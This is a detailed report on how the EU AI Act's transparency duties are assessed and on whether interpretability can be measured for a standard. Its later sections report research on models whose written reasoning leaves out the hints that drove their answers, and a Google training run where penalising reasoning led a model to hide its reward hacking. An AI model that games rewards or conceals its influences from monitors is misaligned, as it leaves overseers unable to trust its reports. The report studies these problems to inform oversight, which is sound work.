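The Commission objects to the concept of risk in ISO/IEC 42001, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", whether positive or negative. Under this definition, losing customers to a competitor would be a risk for a credit-scoring company, even if no bank wrongly denied anyone a loan.

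That criticism needs some qualification, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of how AI systems affect individuals and society. But the company decides which outsiders' needs to address through its management system, and can exclude controls if it justifies doing so. Article 17 of the Act lists what a provider's quality management system must include, so a company could have a sound ISO/IEC 42001 system that omits something on the list.

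The European Commission requested the standard that became EN 18286 because of this mismatch, according to its question-and-answer page *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*. The Joint Research Centre thought the new standard could still refer to some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, so companies that already follow that older standard need not start from nothing.

### Graded transparency in IEEE 7001

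IEEE 7001-2021, from the engineering association IEEE, differs from ISO/IEC 12792 in that it grades the transparency of autonomous systems, including software, from 0 to 5. It has separate scales for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A system could therefore reach level 4 for users but only level 1 for investigators.

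The scale for users works roughly as follows, again with invented examples.

| Level | What users receive | Example for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency | A score without instructions |
| 1 | Accessible information about how the system behaves | A manual with typical cases |
| 2 | Interactive training material | Practice with fictional applicants |
| 3 | On request, an explanation of what the system just did | "Why did this applicant get a 31?" |
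| 4 | On request, an explanation of what it would do in a given situation | "What if she had missed no payments?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanations that adapt to the user | More detail for a new officer than for an experienced one |

An assessor can test these levels much more easily than "sufficiently transparent". If a provider claims level 4, the assessor can ask the system a what-if question and check whether it answers. A bank could also write a minimum level into its contract, and a regulator could set different minimums for different uses. A provider could use the assessment result as supporting evidence but would gain no presumption of conformity, because IEEE is not a European standards body.

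The levels mainly measure which information and functions are available, not how well people understand them, so a higher level is not always better. A system that gives confusing answers to what-if questions could reach level 4, while one with an excellent manual that every officer understands stays at level 1. The what-if function does allow one further check. If the system predicts a score of 60 for the applicant without her missed payments, the assessor can submit the changed application and see whether it scores 60.

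There is little evidence from real use. Alan Winfield, who chaired the drafting group, and colleagues published worked examples in 2021 that used fictional systems. The examples show how to assign the levels, but not whether independent assessors would give a real product the same level, or whether loan officers with a level 4 system make better decisions than those with a level 1 system.

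## Who checks that a system conforms, and what evidence do they see?

In most cases, the provider checks its own system. Article 43 of the AI Act sets out three routes for conformity assessment. The route depends on the system's use and, for some systems, on whether the provider has applied harmonised standards.

| Kind of system | Normal route | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as CV screening and credit scoring | The provider assesses the system itself (internal control, Annex VI) | None at present |
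| Annex III, point 1: biometric systems | A notified body assesses the system and the provider's quality management system (Annex VII) | The provider can choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I, Section A) | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Where the product law allows it, the manufacturer can do without a third party, but only if it has applied standards or common specifications that cover all of Articles 8 to 15 |

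### When missing standards bring in a notified body

The biometric route covers remote identification, emotion recognition and systems that use biometric data to sort people into categories. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a provider of such a system must go to a notified body if no harmonised standards or common specifications exist, or if it has applied a standard only in part. If the Commission restricts part of a standard when citing it, the provider needs the notified body only for that part.

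EN 18286, the only standard cited by October 2026, deals mainly with quality management. If the duties applied today, biometric providers would therefore need a notified body. They might still need one on 2 December 2027, even if the transparency standard were the only one late. The wording leaves some room for argument because it doesn't specify how many of the legal requirements the standards must cover.

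A missing standard has no such effect on a CV-screening tool. Its provider uses internal control whether it has followed every standard or none.

Under the biometric rule, citing a transparency standard could also reduce outside scrutiny, because providers that apply all the standards can stop using notified bodies. If the standard required only documents, a face recognition company could replace an external examination with a checklist it fills in itself. The reduced scrutiny would be easier to defend if the standard included a demanding test.

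For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a market surveillance authority (a public body that checks products on the market) takes the notified body's place. If a company builds an emotion recognition system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office is responsible for the third-party assessment. The amended Article 75 in the Official Journal of the European Union requires the Commission to entrust that assessment to a notified body, and the provider pays for it.

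### What the assessor examines

According to Standard Intelligence, an unofficial guide to the Act, Annex VI requires the provider to verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that the technical documentation shows compliance with Articles 8 to 15, and that the way it designs, develops and monitors the system matches that documentation. The provider wrote the documents it checks, and Annex VI does not require any new test.

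Technical documentation is the main evidence on the other routes too. Annex IV requires it to include design choices, information about the training data, test logs and an explanation of why the performance metrics suit the system. An assessor can challenge that explanation. If the provider of a CV-ranking tool measured only how often it agreed with past hiring decisions, the assessor could ask why those decisions were a good benchmark. Annex IV does not require the provider to include the trained model.

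Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body may require more evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself. Suppose an emotion recognition company submits only a manual as evidence that users can interpret an "anger" score. The notified body could ask the company to test this with 60 users, or run the test itself. It can refuse a certificate, but must give detailed reasons. After certification, it audits the provider periodically and decides whether changes to the system require a new assessment.

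A notified body can demand a transparency test even where no standard contains one, but it would have to choose the pass mark itself, and another body might choose a lower one. Providers can apply to any notified body, which gives them a reason to look for a lenient one. They must declare that they have not filed the same application elsewhere, but this doesn't stop them from comparing bodies before they apply.

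### The quality management system as evidence

EN 18286 determines much of the paperwork an assessor sees. The final standard may differ in detail from its enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (October 2025).

Clause 8.3.2 of the draft requires the provider to turn its legal duties, including transparency, into system requirements that are complete, unambiguous and possible to verify or validate. Clause 8.4 requires reproducible test procedures with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. To conform, a provider would have to write something like "at least 80% of recruiters shall read the score correctly" in its design documents, rather than copy "sufficiently transparent" into them, then run the test and keep the results.

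This is the closest the cited standard is likely to come to a testable transparency requirement. However, the provider sets the limit, and even a very low one could satisfy clause 8.4. An authority could still argue that the tool breached Article 13. "Other suitable measures" might also include a review by the provider's own experts, with no users involved.

Annex ZA of the draft has a table linking the draft's clauses to Article 17, the first sentence of Article 11(1) and Article 72, which covers monitoring after sale. The table does not include Article 13. Where no cited standard fully covers a legal requirement, clause 4.4.3 obliges the provider to justify its own measures and supply "objective evidence" that the system meets the requirement. Under this clause, an assessor could reasonably ask for a reading test or reject a file that contained only the designers' opinions.

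Other clauses require the provider to gather evidence after the sale. It must track whether its risk controls work, using feedback from deployers and affected people as well as the system's logs. It needs a process for giving authorities the logs it controls when they ask. It must also check components from other companies, so a CV-tool provider that buys a language model must include that model in its quality management system.

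A planned standard on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, should explain how assessors use this material. Work on it had not begun in August 2025, according to a list of the committee's projects. Two months later, an annex to the draft of EN 18286 described it, apparently under the wrong number, as a framework for using the quality management documents as evidence and checking that they cover everything in Article 17. The description doesn't mention how an assessor would judge whether users understand an output.

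### Access to data, the trained model and source code

Documents are sometimes not enough. The Act therefore gives notified bodies and market surveillance authorities access to more of the system, under different conditions.

| Material | Notified body (Annex VII) | Market surveillance authority (Article 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Training, validation and test data | Full access where relevant, limited to what its task requires | Full access where relevant, limited to what its task requires |
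| Trained model and its relevant parameters | On a reasoned request, if necessary to assess conformity and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient | No specific rule |
| Source code | No specific rule | On a reasoned request, if necessary to assess conformity and checks based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient |

These rules are the closest the Act comes to inspection of a high-risk system's internal mechanism. A neural network's source code may be a few hundred lines that define its structure and training, while what it learned is in its parameters, which can number in the millions. With the code alone, an authority could see how a company trained its CV tool but not what the tool had learned from past hiring decisions. Authorities might obtain the parameters under the EU's general law on market surveillance, which also lets them demand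 technical data and access to embedded software.

A notified body gets access to a model's parameters only as a last resort. Suppose an emotion recognition system highlights the mouth as its reason for reporting anger. The notified body would first cover the mouth in 1,000 test images and see whether the output changed. It could ask for the parameters only if tests like this didn't settle whether the explanation was accurate. This protects trade secrets and avoids expensive work when simple tests are enough. But some faults might be visible only inside the model, and an assessor who has seen no sign of them from outside has no grounds for requesting access.

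Access to the model must also be necessary for the notified body to assess a legal requirement. Articles 8 to 15 don't require anyone to understand the model's internal mechanism, so a body that wanted to study it would have to base its request on another requirement, such as robustness or accuracy.

The AI Office has broader powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a language model developer sold a CV-screening tool based on its model, the AI Office could order the developer to provide "access to, and explanations relating to" the tool. It could also inspect offices in the EU and appoint outside experts. The power to order access is not explicitly limited to a last resort. However, the recitals to the Omnibus forbid the AI Office to use general powers to get around the limits on more specific ones, so it is unclear whether such an order could include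 access to the parameters.

### A CV-screening tool from test to declaration

The provider of a CV-screening tool would go through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a transparency requirement and a test plan. The lower end of the 95% interval for recruiters who read the score correctly must reach 80%.
2. It tests 60 recruiters, of whom 55 pass, and puts the signed and dated report in the technical documentation.
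3. It carries out the three checks in Annex VI.
4. It signs the EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes sole responsibility for the claim that the tool meets the Act's requirements. It also adds the CE marking, the sign that a product complies with EU law.
5. It registers the tool in the EU's public database and starts selling it.

Outsiders first see evidence on transparency at step 5, unless the provider shares some earlier. The registration includes the instructions for use and a short description of the tool's operating logic, but not the report on the reading test. An authority can demand the report, perhaps after a complaint, but for many tools this may never happen. An employer could require the report before buying the tool.

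If the provider had skipped the reading test and recorded only that two of its managers found the display clear, the declaration, the CE marking and the database entry could all look the same.

A body that enforces equality law might also want the report, for example if recruiters seem to misread older applicants' scores. Before the Omnibus, the Act let such bodies request documents directly from the provider. Now they must ask the market surveillance authority, which obtains the documents from the provider if necessary. These bodies keep any powers they have under other laws.

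The provider must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool. If the tool keeps learning after it is sold, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. A provider could therefore describe regular score adjustments in advance and avoid a new assessment for each one, even if some recruiters kept interpreting the new scores as they had the old ones.

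### Two studies of assessment in practice

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed an emotion recognition system from an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's facial expression. They used a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer instead of Annex VI. Nobody maintained the original software any more, so they rebuilt it, assessed the copy, improved it and assessed it again.

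The first version chose the right one of four emotions about 54% of the time. Guessing would achieve 25%, so this looked like a usable, if weak, system. But when the researchers tested it further, they found that its confidence in its answers was only about 27%. They also measured entropy, which shows how evenly a model spreads its probabilities across the possible answers:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

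Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to emotion *i*. If it gives all four emotions the same probability, *H* is ln 4, or about 1.386. The first version scored 1.38, so it barely distinguished between the emotions. Documentation that reported only accuracy did not show this.

The improved version reached 68% accuracy, above the assessment's 60% minimum. Its entropy fell to 0.53 and its confidence rose to 79%. The researchers count these changes as better reliability, which is only partly right. If the 79% is an average over the same test images, the new model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 11 percentage points, so a user who took its confidence at face value would trust it too much.

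The study also shows how much judgement self-assessment involves. The improved system was right for only 46% of faces of people aged 70 or over, but it still passed on fairness. The researchers explained that they could not find more training data and that older people were not the installation's main audience. They added that the problem would have to be solved before the system was put to other uses. An independent assessor might have accepted this explanation or limited the certificate to younger viewers.

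Autischer and colleagues covered two of the catalogue's six subjects, reliability and fairness. They left out others, including transparency, for lack of time. The study is therefore good evidence that tests can reveal problems that don't appear in documents, but not that a provider can assess transparency well. The assessment route it followed is also unavailable for now, because emotion recognition is one of the biometric uses that require a notified body while standards are missing.

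Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, examined the rules without assessing a real system. They compared the Act with existing regulation for deep learning systems that look for defects in high-risk medical devices, such as heart valves and pacemakers, during manufacture. Device makers already have a widely accepted formula for the number of items in a test:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

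*R* is the detection rate the manufacturer wants to demonstrate, and *C* is the confidence it wants in the result. High-risk inspections typically use 99% for *R* and 95% for *C*. At those values, the system must detect all 299 defective devices in the test. An assessor can check this easily because the method and the pass mark are clear.

In practice, finding enough defects for the test is difficult. A factory that produced one faulty valve in every 1,000 would have to make about 299,000 to supply it. Manufacturers can use artificial defects instead, but these may be easier or harder for the system to detect than real ones. Zanon Diaz and colleagues also list explainability among the areas where the Act diverges from device regulation. The formula is little help with explainability because it works only when each test item has a clear right answer, such as whether a valve is cracked. Two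 engineers may disagree about whether an explanation is adequate.

The study had to infer that these inspection systems are high-risk. The Omnibus has since excluded AI that companies use solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, but not AI whose failure would endanger health, as a missed crack in a heart valve clearly could. But the Act defines a safety component as part of a product or of an AI system, and the inspection system stays in the factory, so it may not qualify. Some manufacturers may therefore be unsure whether they need a conformity assessment.

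### Will enough notified bodies be ready?

It is uncertain how many notified bodies will be available when the duties for biometric systems begin in December 2027. National authorities have to designate these bodies, and some countries were slow to set up those authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, an overview of national authorities, found that a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline, not all member states had formally designated theirs.

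The Omnibus introduced codes that specify what each body may assess. Emotion recognition has its own code, and other codes cover technologies such as generative AI and expert systems. The codes should stop a body that has only worked with simple rule-based software from certifying a large language model. They could also leave very few bodies qualified for a particular combination of use and technology.

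For a transitional period, bodies that already certify products such as medical devices can also assess the AI in those products, if authorities have checked certain aspects of their competence and independence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the recitals, the transitional period lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the duties for AI in regulated products begin. Bodies that apply close to the deadline may not be designated in time.

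Late standards also make work harder for notified bodies. *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a paper on medical AI, predicts that missing standards will cause compliance problems and costs for both them and developers. It adds that the problem may be surmountable, because assessors can also refer to the state of the art.

Separate standards cover the competence of the assessors. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that Europe's association of accreditation bodies prefers EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for product certifiers, for bodies that work under Annex VII, because these bodies examine a system's technical documentation as well as the company's management. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is narrower and covers bodies that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42007, which was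 still a draft in 2025, is meant to guide the design of certification schemes for AI systems. Neither ISO/IEC 42006 nor ISO/IEC 42007 addresses how well a loan officer or recruiter must understand an output.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work for the German accreditation body, also found a gap in the route for regulated products. Many product laws allow procedures that don't include audits of the company's quality management system, although such audits are central to Annex VII. The amended Article 43(3) closes much of this gap by adding an assessment of the quality management system and continued surveillance. The AI Act can still be criticised because a product that needs no third-party assessment under its own law generally doesn't count as high-risk, even if adding AI makes it more dangerous.

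### Arguments for and against self-assessment

The first argument for internal control is that the provider knows the system. It has the model, the data and the engineers, and can test every update without waiting for an outside assessor. External assessment of every CV tool and credit-scoring system would be expensive, especially for small companies, and there might not be enough qualified assessors. Recital 125 of the Act cites certifiers' limited experience as a reason to restrict third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase". Providers that break the rules also risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

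The case against self-assessment is that the provider chooses the test, sets the pass mark and benefits from a pass. Even an honest provider can make mistakes, because designers who have worked with a score for two years may believe that its meaning is obvious. Fines deter this kind of mistake only if authorities check enough technical files to find it.

Notified bodies are not fully independent either. They are often private companies, and critics object that they have contracts with the providers they assess. Without an agreed test for transparency, an outside assessor may also just replace the provider's opinion with its own. Even so, it would probably notice if a file contained no evidence from users.

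The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to the other uses in Annex III without a new law. Under Article 43(6), it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It could, for instance, require an outside review of the transparency tests for CV-screening tools and leave the rest of the assessment to providers. To judge whether this is worthwhile, it would need to know how often providers' own assessments miss problems. Authorities could find this out by inspecting a random sample of technical files.

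## Can the interpretability of an AI system be measured reliably enough for a standard?

It depends on which kind of interpretability the standard covers. Researchers can already measure whether people understand an output, and a committee could set a pass mark for that. For some systems, they can also measure how faithful an explanation is, if everyone uses the same definition of faithfulness. But no existing measure can reliably show that someone has identified a model's internal mechanism.

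The table applies the three kinds to a credit-scoring system that gives an applicant a score of 31 and displays "four missed payments" as the main reason.

| What the standard tests | Question about the 31 | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| User understanding | Does the loan officer know what a 31 means, and notice when it is wrong? | Share of officers who read scores correctly and reject wrong ones |
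| Faithfulness of the explanation | Did the missed payments really lower the score? | Change in the score when a tester removes the missed payments |
| Internal mechanism | Which computation turned missed payments into a lower score? | Change in the score when a tester alters that computation |

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

The reading test for the CV tool measures whether recruiters know what a score means. Recruiters who know this can still miss a wrong score, so their ability to catch errors needs a separate test. Most of the experiments below found that explanations didn't help people catch errors.

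Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with about 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some participants also saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two or eight features of each apartment. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. If *m* is the model's prediction, *g* is the participant's guess at it and *e* is the participant's own estimate, the two main measures are:

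simulation error = |*m* − *g*|

deviation = |*m* − *e*|

A small simulation error means the participant can predict what the model will do. Deviation measures how far the participant departs from the model's output, so a large deviation is desirable when the model has made a serious mistake.

Participants who saw a formula with two features best predicted the model's prices. But the formula did not help them catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and therefore overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who had seen a formula stayed closer to that inflated price than those who had not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

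The likely cause was information overload. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. A laboratory could therefore get different results for the same explanation depending on what the screen shows and whether participants make their own estimates first, so a standard would have to specify both.

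The formula was also a perfectly faithful explanation, because it *was* the model. Faithfulness alone did not help people catch errors.

Language models produce longer and more fluent explanations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers, some of them wrong, from a fictional language model called Theta. They varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The table shows how often the participants' own final answers were right.

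| Theta's answer | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations led people to agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. People agreed with its wrong answers less often when it gave sources, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, but those a language model supplies are not always so.

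These figures also show why a standard should require separate results for right and wrong outputs. If Theta were right 90% of the time and the percentages stayed the same, people would answer about 72% of questions correctly with explanations and 63% without. Judged by overall accuracy, the explanations would be a clear success, even though people who saw them caught fewer errors. A bank might accept that trade-off, but applicants with wrong scores would be worse off.

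Asking users for their opinion is a poor substitute for testing their decisions, although it would be cheaper. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well Theta justified its answers. Answers with an explanation and no sources averaged 5.52 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong.

Two experiments from 2026 point the same way:

- Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked 80 people to check a language model's solutions to four maths problems, two of which were wrong. One group saw the model's reasoning split into labelled, self-contained steps. They found it easier to use and more useful than the other group found ordinary reasoning, but judged only 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and guessing would have achieved 50%.
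- Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people's decisions more accurate overall. But people with explanations also followed the advice more often regardless of whether it was right, and that alone improves accuracy when most of the advice is right.

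Mishra and colleagues also let some participants see separate assessments based on the car's photos and on its specifications. People trusted the advice more when the two assessments agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. More information about how a system works can therefore make its advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to see.

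Some evidence is more favourable. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that identified the relevant evidence for a fact-check and related it to the AI system's verdict. People who saw them followed wrong advice no more often than people without explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that the explanations did not reduce reliance on wrong advice either. In medicine, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance. But that measure combined accepting right advice with rejecting wrong advice, so it could rise even if clinicians caught no more errors. Catching errors matters for patients because *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that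 wrong AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in 9 of the 10 studies that examined it.

User understanding can therefore be measured, but the drafters of a standard cannot assume that any particular explanation improves it. The provider has to test its own product, including on cases where the output is wrong. This test does not need a huge sample if the standard sets a fixed pass mark, such as officers rejecting 70% of clearly wrong scores. Proving that the explanation itself has a small effect requires a much larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 21.8% to 17.2% seen in the experiment with Theta, a laboratory would need roughly 1,160 independent answers from people given explanations and as many from people without them.

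### Is the explanation faithful?

One common way to measure faithfulness is to remove the features that an explanation cites and see how much the output changes:

deletion score = predicted probability with all features − predicted probability without the cited features

If a model puts an applicant's probability of default at 0.90, and removing the missed payments and the short employment history lowers it to 0.40, the deletion score is the difference, 0.50. A higher score means the cited features mattered more to the prediction.

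Two laboratories could still get different scores for the same explanation. Most models need a value in every field, so a tester has to replace "four missed payments" with another value. Zero, the average for all applicants and a value from another applicant could each give a different result. The score also needs a comparison. If removing two features at random lowers the probability by 0.45, a deletion score of 0.50 is unimpressive. When two features, such as postcode and income, carry much of the same information, removing one may change little even if the model relied on it.

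Another approach is to compare explanation methods with each other. Top-*k* agreement is the share of the *k* most important features that two methods have in common. If each method lists five features and two appear on both lists, the agreement is 2/5, or 0.4.

The meaning of this number also depends on how many features the system has and how long the lists are. In a system with 40 features, two random lists of five would have an average agreement of 0.125, so 0.4 is well above chance. With only seven features, two lists of five must share at least three, so the agreement cannot fall below 0.6. A provider could therefore raise its result just by making the lists longer.

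*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) used this measure along with stricter ones, which also check whether the methods rank the features in the same order and agree on whether each feature raised or lowered the output. It found that popular methods often disagreed. A bank that runs two methods on one rejection may therefore get two different lists of reasons, with little evidence about which to trust.

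*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) reported an earlier and more worrying result. It tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. Replacing what the model had learned with random numbers should have changed the highlights completely. For some methods they barely changed, so those methods could not have been explaining what the model had learned. Other methods passed. The check takes little computation and has a clear expected result, which makes it a good candidate for a standard, but it only rules out the worst methods.

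*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that different methods of explaining it agree more often. This may give users more consistent explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. If a standard required an agreement score of at least 0.8, a provider could train its model to reach that score without making either explanation more faithful.

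The provider's interests make this problem worse. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) argues that a complex model's decision has no single true explanation of this kind. A provider that expects a dispute can therefore choose an explanation that neither the affected person nor an examiner can successfully contest. For instance, it could try four respected methods on its credit-scoring system and, without falsifying anything, adopt the one that never lists the postcode among the top five reasons.

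A standard could limit this freedom by fixing the method in advance or letting the assessor choose it. If it also specified the replacement values, the comparison with random features and the minimum deletion score, two laboratories should get similar results. None of this is necessary for a points table with ten factors, because the explanation can list the points.

Even a well-specified deletion test checks only the features the explanation cites. To find out whether the explanation wrongly omits the postcode, an assessor would have to vary the postcode and see whether the score changes.

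### Can people rely on a model's written reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion, and a standard could easily require providers to log it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the reasoning the model actually used. Since that internal process is hard to read, researchers mostly look for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour.

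In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions information that influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model changed its answer to A only when the hint was present, they inferred that the hint had influenced it and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

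Those models are now old, and the results of later studies vary. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a study that found a large improvement in three reasoning models but tested only hints in which the user suggests an answer. Other work it reviews suggests that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. Passing a faithfulness test on maths questions would therefore be weak evidence that a model is faithful when it assesses loan applications.

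*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reverses the experiment by inserting hints directly into the reasoning of three models and generating 45,000 responses. The hints influenced the answers, but the models did not acknowledge them. Written reasoning can therefore affect the answer, but the model's own account of what influenced that answer is unreliable.

Correct answers do not guarantee sound reasoning either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on artificial school maths problems for which a program could check every written step. On familiar kinds of problem, correct answers and valid steps nearly always went together. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid steps. The experiment did not measure faithfulness, since a model may have reasoned well internally and written the steps down badly, but it gives assessors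 a reason to include cases unlike those in the training data.

*Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well someone can use the written reasoning to detect a problem. A lending model might write that an applicant missed two payments and recently changed jobs. Both facts may have affected the score, but if the postcode did too and the model leaves it out, a reader looking for discrimination will find nothing. Length can also make reasoning hard to check. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who checked reasoning for errors described the text as too long and repetitive, and turned to web searches and their own knowledge.

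A standard could include a hint test and require a model to mention, for example, at least 90% of the hints that influence its answers. The assessor would have to keep the hints secret, because a provider could otherwise train the model to mention those particular hints. The assessor would also learn little about influences other than the planted hints.

### What happened when Google penalised written reasoning

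A small training run at Google, which was not part of any released model, shows how such a requirement could backfire. Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score in training without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

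Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) on the forum LessWrong, states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Meanwhile, the features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less.

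In a comparable Google run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence, although these runs were small and the size of the effect could differ in larger ones.

The danger extends to any criterion based on how an explanation looks. A standard might require that a credit-scoring system's explanations never refer to an applicant's neighbourhood. The provider could meet this by removing the postcode from the system's calculations, or by training the system not to mention it. The second option is easier and could produce identical explanations, so an assessor can tell the difference only by testing the decisions, for example by submitting the same application with 100 different postcodes. Requirements for clear or concise explanations carry a similar risk if the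 provider trains the system directly on the assessor's scores.

### Can anyone measure the internal mechanism?

Researchers identify a mechanism by looking for the parts of a model that carry out a particular computation. They use benchmarks to compare methods for finding these parts.

Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, created a benchmark with four tasks and five language models. It has two tracks:

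- **Finding circuits.** A circuit is the set of components and connections that matter most for a task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, explains that the organisers measured how faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduced the model's behaviour and combined the results into one score. A method does well if a small circuit reproduces most of the behaviour.
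- **Finding variables.** Here the method has to locate where a model represents a specific quantity. In an addition problem, this could be whether to carry a one. The tester changes the supposed variable inside the model and checks whether the answer changes as expected.

The second track comes close to providing the kind of evidence a standard would need. If someone claims that a certain part of a credit model represents missed payments, a tester can predict how changing that part should affect the score, then make the change. The claim fails if the resulting score doesn't match the prediction.

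Mueller and colleagues found clear differences between methods, which suggests that the benchmark measures something real. The best method for finding variables learns from examples labelled with the variable, so it can find a variable only if the researcher already knows what to look for. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that needs no such labels, did no better than the model's raw neurons. The competition later in 2025 substantially improved results on both tracks, so the ranking of methods is still changing.

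A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. *SAEBench* (2025) introduced a set of measures for judging sparse autoencoders, because earlier evaluations had each covered only one aspect of their quality.

Chanin (2026) then tested the measures themselves in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Some gave repeatable results. One measure of how well a few features can identify a concept averaged 0.800, and a difference of 0.008 between two runs was meaningful. Another measure checks whether removing the features for one concept leaves other concepts alone. At one setting it averaged 0.094, and two results had to differ by 0.083 before the difference was meaningful. At another setting, its scores fell as the autoencoders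 received more training, when they should have risen.

Chanin also trained four similar autoencoder designs three times each, starting from different random numbers. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four designs. Chanin then compared the measures' rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.44 for very different autoencoders and 0.08 for similar ones. Two laboratories that chose different measures could therefore easily disagree about which autoencoder was best.

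Four of the seven measures that worked assess how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity, but accurate reconstruction does not prove that the autoencoder has found the right features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and found that one design improved its reconstruction without learning those features. Artificial data are an advance because they let researchers check a tool's results, but a tool that passes may still fail on a real language model.

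The larger difficulty for a standard is that these benchmarks evaluate research tools, not products. Even an excellent autoencoder would not show whether a provider understood its own credit-scoring system. A committee could not yet justify a pass mark for such understanding, and the Commission's request doesn't require it to rely on methods that are still experimental. The committee could instead write a narrower rule requiring any provider that claims to know how its system computes something to predict the effect of changing that computation, make the change and report whether the prediction was correct.

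### Are user tests enough for the AI Act?

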